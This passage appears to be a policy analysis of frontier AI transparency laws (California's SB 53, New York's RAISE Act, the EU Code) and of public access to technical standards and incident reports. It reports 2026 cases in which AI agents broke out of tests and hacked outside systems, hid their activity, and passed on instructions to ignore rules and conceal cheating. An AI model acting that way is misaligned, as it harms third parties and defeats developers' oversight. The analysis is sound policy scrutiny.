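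New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess the developers and issue annual reports, from which the public might eventually learn things that the companies leave out. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

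The table compares who receives each document in California and the EU. The last column shows what a developer can normally withhold unless an investigation or a lawsuit reveals it.

| Document | What the public receives | What the regulator receives | What stays inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, California | The text, with any redactions described | The same public text | Redacted passages; internal guidance on applying the framework |
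| Transparency report, California | Basic facts and, from large developers, summaries of risk assessments | The same public text | The full assessments |
| Assessment of internal use, California | Nothing | A confidential summary, normally every three months | The full assessment |
| Critical safety incident report, California | Anonymised, combined information once a year | The developer's report | Internal records of the incident |
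| Framework, EU Code | A summary, where necessary | The full text | Internal guidance on applying the framework |
| Model report, EU Code | A summary, where necessary | The full report | Working papers behind the report |

California's regulator sees little more of a company's framework than the public does, so the state relies heavily on the published wording when it enforces the law.

### How a company's promise becomes a legal duty

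Before 2026, a company that broke its own framework risked bad publicity and perhaps a claim that it had deceived its customers. SB 53 now requires large developers to "comply with" their frameworks. Only the attorney general can sue a company for violating this requirement, and can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

The invented company would have violated SB 53 by releasing a model before finishing its tests if its framework included the promise to test first. If the company then announced that it had followed its framework, it could commit a second violation, because large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. Frontier developers of any size also may not make such statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it.

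The ban on false statements doesn't apply if the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The law makes no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A company that honestly and reasonably misread its own rule could therefore escape a penalty for claiming it had complied, but still face one for not complying. A court would first have to decide what the rule required.

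This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. If the invented company replaces "adequate" with "95%", it gains nothing under SB 53 and can be fined when its filter stops only 94%. A company might still publish the number to win the trust of customers or governments, but its lawyers will probably advise against it.

A company can also change its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Suppose a company loosens a safeguard on Monday, releases a model on Tuesday and publishes the new text four weeks later. Until then, the public would be reading a rule that the company no longer followed. The law doesn't clearly settle whether the old text or the new one applied on Tuesday.

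Companies with two frameworks, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, have another way to limit their duty to comply. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats the law's list of crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft) when it defines loss of control. A company could make modest promises in the framework written for the law and more ambitious ones in the other. The duty might then cover only the modest promises, although falsely claiming to have kept the others could still be illegal.

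The penalty is also small for the companies it applies to. Legislators reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns more than $500 million a year. Under the EU's AI Act, fines for developers of these models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

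The first public test of the duty to comply came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI launched under its rules for High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI treated the model as High because it said it "cannot rule out the possibility" that the model has reached that level.

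The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with High cyber capability, so that they don't deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide what they can do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before it released the model.

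OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. A reader could think that High cyber capability alone required the safeguards for internal deployment. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods.

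An outside reader had understood the clause much as the Midas Project did, long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published when the 2025 version came out, lists safeguards against misalignment among the requirements that High cyber capability triggers, at least for large-scale internal deployment, though it qualifies this with "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, was more certain and wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

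Some of these readers have a stake in how the clause is interpreted. Encode sponsored SB 53 and the Midas Project supported it, so both would like to see the state enforce it. OpenAI has an even more obvious interest in its own reading. The earlier interpretation, qualified with "probably", may be the best evidence of the three, because its author had no complaint to defend and still wasn't sure what the clause required.

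OpenAI's interpretation mattered because, if the clause applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, the company would have struggled to show that it had complied. It monitored how its staff used the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this monitoring couldn't prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model met the second condition. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had made long-range autonomy a subject for research, without the formal thresholds that the company sets for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on proxies. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on these proxies, and that internal expert judgements, including the Safety Advisory Group's,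 confirmed this.

Some evidence in the system card supports the opposite conclusion. OpenAI thought the model's results in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

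There is evidence for OpenAI's view as well. The model didn't complete any of the realistic, multi-stage attacks that the security company Irregular gave it. Working on one problem for a long time is also easier than secretly sabotaging a research project or escaping from a company's computers. OpenAI may well have been right that the model couldn't do such things.

The bigger problem is that OpenAI used two standards of proof. It applied the cyber rules because it couldn't rule out High cyber ability, but it didn't apply the misalignment rules because it had no evidence yet of sufficient autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards even on its own reading of the rules. OpenAI didn't explain why it treated the two abilities differently.

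Calvin thought OpenAI should have admitted that it hadn't followed its plan, or changed the plan before the release. OpenAI presented its note as a clarification and promised to make the meaning more explicit in a later version. eWeek reported that OpenAI was still preparing that version in August 2026. A clarification that removes a duty most readers thought was there looks a lot like the unpublished instructions Fuller warned about. OpenAI at least published its interpretation when it released the model, but that was too late for anyone to rely on it.

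The dispute has not produced an authoritative reading of the clause. California's attorney general wouldn't tell Nolan whether there was an investigation. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the Midas Project can't ask a court to decide the question. The state's November 2026 lawsuit makes a broad allegation about OpenAI's culture, but it doesn't settle what the clause means either. If the attorney general looked into the complaint and dropped it, the public might never learn whether he agreed with OpenAI's reading or thought a case would be too hard to prove.

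### Is disclosure enough?

Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposed a similar law before SB 53 took its final form. It would require the largest developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks and a system card for each model, though they could redact sensitive information. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so that existing whistleblower laws could protect employees who exposed the lie. Anthropic suggested that the law might apply to companies above about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual spending on research or equipment. SB 53 adopted much of this plan but covers fewer companies, because its revenue threshold is five times as high.

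Anthropic mainly argues that nobody yet knows which safety methods work best. A law that prescribes particular tests could soon be out of date, whereas a disclosure law lets companies improve their methods and lets others compare them. In its letter supporting SB 53, quoted by the Assembly committee, Anthropic added that companies might otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. It also wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. This suggests that the requirements are modest and that Anthropic would have to change little to meet them, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

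The Assembly committee wanted disclosure for a different reason. Citing the governor's expert group, it compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. The developers know more about their models' risks than anyone else. The comparison supports SB 53's transparency reports, but it also counts against the decision to keep assessments of internal use confidential, because the tobacco companies hid their internal research.

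The business groups mostly argued that the rules were disproportionate. They called a $1 million penalty excessive for what could be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before being penalized. A correction period would make sense for a missing contact address in a transparency report, but it would do much less good if a company had already released a dangerous model without the safeguards it promised, because a later correction can't undo the harm. SB 53 distinguishes between such violations only by tying the size of the penalty to their severity.

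Other critics think the law asks for too little. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary. He thought this was so little to ask that failing to do it would be "especially embarrassing". Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic revised its promise to pause, which supports part of this criticism. The law may deter a company from breaking a promise, but it doesn't stop the company from publicly replacing the promise with a weaker one.

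Anthropic described SB 53 as applying the principle of "trust but verify". Disclosure gives outsiders something to verify, but legislators removed the planned independent audits, so the law doesn't require anyone to check what companies disclose. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog called the Midas Project found a likely mismatch without an audit, by comparing two published documents, and made OpenAI explain itself. But it couldn't see the internal judgements on autonomy that OpenAI cited in its answer.

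Congress may decide how much of this continues, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a 269-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan with transparency rules similar to those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation formal authority and $100 million a year. The article calls it the most serious AI safety bill so far, but reports that people who work on AI safety disagree about whether it is good enough. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* reports that Obernolte and Trahan have introduced the FRONTIER Act.

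## Can the public read the technical standards that the rules cite?

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it uses national and international standards, so a company can publish its whole framework and still send readers to a document they have to buy. A US regulation can also require factories to follow a private standard just by giving its title and edition, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The standard then binds the factories, but its text doesn't appear in the published regulations, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out. The EU gives a legal advantage to companies that follow certain standards, but publishes only the standards' titles and numbers. A company's framework can name a standard without even promising to follow it.

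### A paid standard and a free one

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known international standard on AI. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to manage its work with AI. The organisation must assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. ISO (2023) designed the standard for any organisation that provides or uses AI, from a bank with a chatbot to a frontier developer. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

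A copy of the standard costs 225 Swiss francs from ISO or IEC, which publish it jointly. An AI company can easily afford that, but a citizen checking a framework that cites five standards at that price would have to pay 1,125 francs. ISO offers a free sample, but its samples usually include only the introduction, scope and definitions, not the requirements.

A joint committee of ISO and IEC drafted the standard. The committee's members are national standards bodies, which choose the experts and cast the votes. Anyone who wants to take part has to go through their own country's body and have time to attend meetings for several years. Most experts can do this only because an employer pays them.

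The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and anyone can download the full text for free. NIST also published drafts and invited public comment. The framework is voluntary guidance on how to govern, map, measure and manage AI risks. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so readers can't use it to work out what a particular company will do.

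### What a reader learns from a citation

Suppose the invented company adds this sentence to its framework: "Our approach to risk takes ISO/IEC 42001 into account." A reader pays 225 francs for the standard to find out whether the company's biological-weapons filter, which stopped 96 of 100 test attempts, is "adequate".

She finds that a company must set its own criteria for acceptable risk, assess its risks against them, and keep records. The standard sets no required percentage for a filter, so the company could choose 95% or 60% and meet the standard either way. The company must also write a statement listing which of the standard's controls it applies and explaining why it leaves out the others. She would learn more from that statement than from the standard, but it is an internal document. The company also promised only to take the standard into account, so it could read the standard,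 reject most of it, and still keep its promise.

She would learn a bit more if the company had a certificate, because an auditor would have checked that the management system existed and worked as the standard requires. But an auditor can certify the system without judging whether 96% is enough to protect the public.

Readers who don't buy this standard miss less than one might expect, because it doesn't specify how to test a filter. If it did, they couldn't tell whether the 100 attempts came from skilled attackers or from a list of obvious questions.

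The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, and ruled it unsuitable. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission explained that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their overall objective and their definitions of "risk". ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include the effect on a company's own goals, such as keeping its customers. The AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to consider how their AI affects people and society, but a company that manages "risk" under the standard may not be using the word as the Act does.

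### Harmonised standards in the EU

The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. A company can comply in some other way, but it has to show that its own method is good enough.

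The Commission's request covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications. It doesn't cover general-purpose models themselves, for which frontier developers can rely on the Code of Practice. Harmonised standards for general-purpose models would also bring a presumption of conformity if they existed, so the rules on who can read harmonised standards may later matter for frontier AI.

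The standards are late. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, set up a joint committee for AI in 2021. The Commission reviewed all the committee's drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Legislators have since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards weren't ready, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations*.

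CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. It covers quality management systems, the subject for which the Commission had rejected ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect from 14 October 2026. Following the standard gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, the Act's article on quality management.

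### The EU ruling on access

In 2018, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards that supported EU laws on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused because of the standards bodies' copyright and said that no overriding public interest justified disclosure, according to Verfassungsblog (2024). The EU's General Court agreed with the Commission in 2021.

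The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the rule of law requires free access to the law. People may need a standard to work out their rights and duties, or to check whether a product complies. The court therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure, even though the standards were copyrighted (Euronews, 2024).

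The ruling didn't abolish copyright in the standards, as Standards Norway, a national standards body, stressed in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question*. People in the EU can ask the Commission for a copy, but that doesn't entitle them to post it online. ISO and IEC went to the General Court in late 2024 to challenge the Commission's release of standards under the ruling.

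Access to EN 18286 widened as the standard progressed. The German standards body DIN (2026) charged €149.80 or more for the draft while it was still open for public comment. The online shop iTeh Standards sells the standard as a download and provides a free sample (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

| Stage of EN 18286 | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Working drafts | Before the public enquiry | The committee and a limited number of Commission staff |
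| Draft for public comment | Until 20 April 2026 in Germany | Anyone interested, through a national body, sometimes for a fee |
| Published standard | From July 2026 | Buyers |
| Standard cited in the Official Journal | From October 2026 | Buyers, and people in the EU who request it from the Commission |

ISO/IEC 42001 is not part of EU law, because the Commission has not cited it. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists a European edition, but adoption by European bodies is not enough, and the Commission has already found the standard unsuitable for Article 17. The ruling therefore doesn't help a reader who wants to check the invented company's citation.

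### Who writes the European standards?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the AI committee and that the public couldn't see who its experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

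The Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard forms part of EU law only after it has been cited, so the 2024 ruling doesn't cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It argued that releasing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also said that it had no record of the experts' employers. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes need consent to reveal who else took part or whom they represent.

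According to a survey cited by the Commission, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. Outsiders can't easily check this because the results are on a platform that requires a login. The "independent" experts in the headline figure could also include consultants with clients in the AI industry.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some drafts private, since experts may be more willing to compromise before they have to defend a position in public. But the Commission's commercial argument doesn't justify hiding the experts' employers, because reading a list of who wrote a standard wouldn't stop anyone from buying it.

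In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the Court of Justice had ruled only on finished standards and had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. The Commission's argument therefore remains untested. On 27 November, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

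### The US ruling on copying

The American case also involved Public.Resource.Org, but it was about whether the group could post standards online, not whether a government had to hand them over. The group had posted hundreds of standards that US laws incorporate. Three standards bodies, including the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), sued it for copyright infringement in 2013. They won at first, but the appeals court sent the case back in 2018 for more evidence.

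In September 2023, the appeals court for the District of Columbia held that non-commercial posting of standards incorporated into law is fair use, an exception to copyright, as the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center summarises. Courts weigh four factors to decide what counts as fair use:

- **Purpose.** Public.Resource.Org made no profit and wanted to tell people what the law was, whereas the standards bodies wanted to promote good technical practice.
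- **Nature of the work.** A standard that has the force of law is a long way from the creative work that copyright mainly protects.
- **Amount copied.** The group copied whole standards, but the law had incorporated whole standards.
- **Effect on the market.** The evidence was unclear. The standards bodies hadn't put a figure on their losses, although the copies had been online for years.

The court didn't decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. It warned that a for-profit copier might have lost, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog. The question of for-profit copying has since come up in Pennsylvania, where ASTM sued UpCodes, which runs a commercial website of building codes. In 2024 a federal judge refused to order UpCodes to remove ASTM's standards while the case continued, and ASTM appealed.

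The decision protects people who post standards the law has incorporated. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the lower court had found that posting standards the law had not incorporated was not fair use. SB 53 doesn't incorporate ISO/IEC 42001, so a watchdog that posted the standard to help people check AI companies' frameworks probably couldn't rely on the ruling.

Congress has considered a compromise, the Pro Codes Act, which would let standards bodies keep their copyright in standards that become law if they post the standards where anyone can read them for free. The bill failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed in the House of Representatives in July 2024, and its sponsors reintroduced it the next year. It would help people look up a single requirement, but it wouldn't guarantee the right to download a standard or publish an annotated copy.

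### Do sales have to pay for drafting?

Standards bodies argue that sales pay for the staff who organise committees, edit drafts and keep standards up to date. If everyone could read the standards for free, the bodies would have to charge participants more or ask governments for money. Higher fees could drive out consumer groups and small companies, which would give large companies even more influence over the rules.

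Governments that use these standards also save money. Gesmer and Updegrove (2023) explain in *Nonprofit Copying and Publication of Laws “Incorporated By Reference” is Fair Use* that private organisations develop most standards in the United States. If those organisations could no longer afford the work, agencies would have to hire their own experts or do without the standards.

One reply is that employers, not sales, pay most of the people who draft standards, often because the employers want a say in the result. There was also no clear evidence of losses in the American case, which suggests that many companies will still buy an official, current copy when a free one exists. But that case involved fields such as fire safety, and standards bodies might lose more sales in AI, where many buyers are small firms that need to read a standard only once.

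Charging for standards hasn't made it cheap to take part in writing them. The Commission acknowledges that cost is still a major obstacle for the groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, even though the EU subsidises them. The consumer group ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year on average and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, for their work on all standards, not just those on AI. If the concern is that free access would give industry more influence, governments could increase these grants without making the public pay to read the standards.

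The funding argument is fairly strong for a standard that companies adopt by choice, because a standards body has no more duty than a textbook publisher to give away its work. It is much weaker once a government gives the standard legal force. Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money?*, sums up the European ruling as holding that harmonised standards "should be freely accessible". The decision to cite EN 18286 obliges the Commission to give out copies, but also brings the standards bodies customers by giving companies a new reason to buy the standard.

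## What does the public learn about safety incidents?

Frameworks and standards describe what a developer intends to do. Outsiders often find out that something else happened only when there is an incident. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report each "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that also receives their assessments of internal use. The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds:

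- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

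The first and third kinds of incident require at least one injured person. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's computers for a day. The developer probably has to report the incident if a patient gets the wrong drug as a result and it damages her kidneys, but probably not if nobody is hurt, even if the agent came close to switching off the ventilators.

According to the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some of the categories on the list to incidents that result in harm. Only the fourth category still covers near misses.

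### Who sees the reports

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

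The public can also report incidents, using the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but reviewing the public's reports is optional.

These reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027, the office will send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out trade secrets and other sensitive information, on the same grounds that let developers redact their frameworks. Readers might learn, for example, that the office reviewed three incidents in a year and that two involved internal use, but not which companies were responsible.

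The office and the attorney general may pass individual reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. If a developer's model attacks an organisation, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell that organisation, although data breach laws may.

The EU's definition is broader. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the Code of Practice, a developer that learns its model was involved has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for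 most other serious harm. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

European officials therefore hear about more incidents than California officials do, and often sooner. The public learns little from this directly, because neither the Act nor the Code entitles anyone outside the authorities to read the reports.

### When people found out in 2026

Several AI agents attacked or misused outside systems in 2026, mostly while their developers were training or testing them. OpenAI's models broke into a database belonging to the company Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that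 its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| Case | When it happened | Who knew before the public | How the public found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | 9–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility later that month | 3 days |
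| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI by 12 August; the agency that runs the portal from 10 September | Australia's prime minister announced it on 24 September | 98 days |
| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement | 3 to 4 months for the earliest breach |
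| OpenAI agents on a dormant German wiki | Spring | OpenAI's leaders, for some weeks | Reuters reported it in early September | Months |
| OpenAI agents sharing local files over the public internet | April | OpenAI | OpenAI published it on 16 September, with its new disclosure rules | About 5 months |
| OpenAI model reaching an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | OpenAI, within minutes | OpenAI reported it by 25 September | 5 days at most |

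The first case became public quickly because Hugging Face had been attacked and had its own users to inform. The last did so because, by 20 September, OpenAI was under investigation and had promised to disclose more.

The Medicare case is the best documented, because an Australian minister tabled almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from them. The agent entered the portal on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had a record of the incident by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed the address for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency in charge. Staff there noticed the email the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline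 that evening.

The email came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice what its agent had done, and at least 29 more passed before the email was sent. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. An agency with a security hole needs a prompt warning more than a complete account, and the portal stayed online for at least 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the incident.

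The harm seems to have been small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

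Albanese's government had not hurried to tell the public either. A Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". A victim may want to keep an incident quiet for as long as the company does, so telling the victim doesn't guarantee that anyone else will find out.

OpenAI knew that its agents had hijacked a German wiki and chose not to disclose it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Without journalists, people outside the company might never have heard about it. OpenAI later said that the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties had made it public.

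Other developers have been slow too. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported similar incidents months after they happened. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, companies disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers discovered them.

### Did SB 53 require any reports?

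*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The four definitions mostly support this. The agents evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack, which are two of the ways a catastrophic risk can arise. But nobody was hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion.

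The fourth definition is harder to rule out. The agents tried to hide what they were doing, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The evaluation was designed to test whether they could exploit software flaws, so the exception for tests that deliberately elicit deception doesn't seem to apply. Whether OpenAI had to report the attack then depends on whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI or only Hugging Face, and whether their behaviour demonstrated a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The increase in risk is debatable. Hundreds of agents attacking a company together looks like evidence of it, but a developer could reply that the agents were only trying to do well on a test.

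The other cases are easier to judge, at least on the published accounts:

- **The Medicare portal.** A report doesn't seem to have been required. The agent got around the portal's restrictions, and there is no sign that it deceived OpenAI or injured anyone.
- **Anthropic's three breaches.** Probably not required. Anthropic attributed them to misconfigured evaluations, so the models may not have needed to deceive anyone to get out.
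- **The wiki and the shared files.** Almost certainly not required, because neither caused an injury or came close to a catastrophe.
- **The outside chatbot.** Probably not required. The model got past a control, but exploiting a faulty network setting isn't obviously deception.

One of the less publicised cases may come closest to the fourth definition. OpenAI reported in September that an unreleased model, during training, passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating. This was deception aimed at the developer, and it apparently happened outside a test designed to produce it. OpenAI could still argue that hiding a shortcut on a training task doesn't make a catastrophe materially more likely. Under SB 53, the developer makes that judgement first, and if it decides not to report the case, the state may never learn of it.

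Even under a wider definition, the 15 days still start only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs could report it long after it happened and still meet the deadline. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI's deadline would have passed by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Australia. But the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach wouldn't have counted toward the 15 days.

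OpenAI has asked California to close part of this gap. In August it called for SB 53 to require monitoring for potential serious incidents while models are in training or evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It meant conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The requirement would have covered the Hugging Face incident and might have covered the Medicare portal incident, but probably not the wiki incident.

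On 18 September, Governor Newsom told state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) likewise concludes that California needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Both proposals concern what the government learns. If reports remain confidential, the public would still learn about a case like the Medicare one from an anonymised summary, perhaps more than a year later.

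### OpenAI's own disclosure rules

On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary procedure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case in which a model's behaviour departed from its intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Safety and alignment teams then investigate and decide whether to disclose the case.

According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations, which include cases that affect third parties, have no fixed timetable. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have been in this category. The public therefore has no date by which to expect a report when a model breaks into someone's computers, though it can expect one quickly when a model hides a mistake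 in a test.

This is partly justified because publishing a security hole before it is fixed helps attackers. OpenAI also intends to publish an initial notice of these cases "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. But it released its first six reports six days after emailing Australia, and they didn't appear to mention the Medicare breach. A government employee who read about the new procedure had to ask colleagues whether OpenAI was about to make the breach public.

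OpenAI complained that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* replied that OpenAI had signed one, the EU's Code of Practice. Both are partly right, because the Code sets clear deadlines for reporting serious incidents but gives much less guidance on episodes like the wiki incident, which embarrassed OpenAI without doing serious harm.

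The six reports also can't be used to estimate how often models misbehave, as OpenAI warned when it published them. In a November lawsuit against the company, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but had told investigators about more than 80. If so, the public knew about roughly a third of them. IBTimes UK cautions that this doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

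Bonta also said OpenAI hadn't provided detailed information on dozens of the incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out for something every major AI lab has found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

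Even if Bonta is right, the lawsuit could make other companies less open, because a developer that tells the state about its models' misbehaviour gives the state material for a complaint. This is the usual argument for confidential reporting, which aviation and nuclear power have used for decades.

### What confidential reporting has achieved elsewhere

In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later a TWA crew, who had not heard the warning, made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

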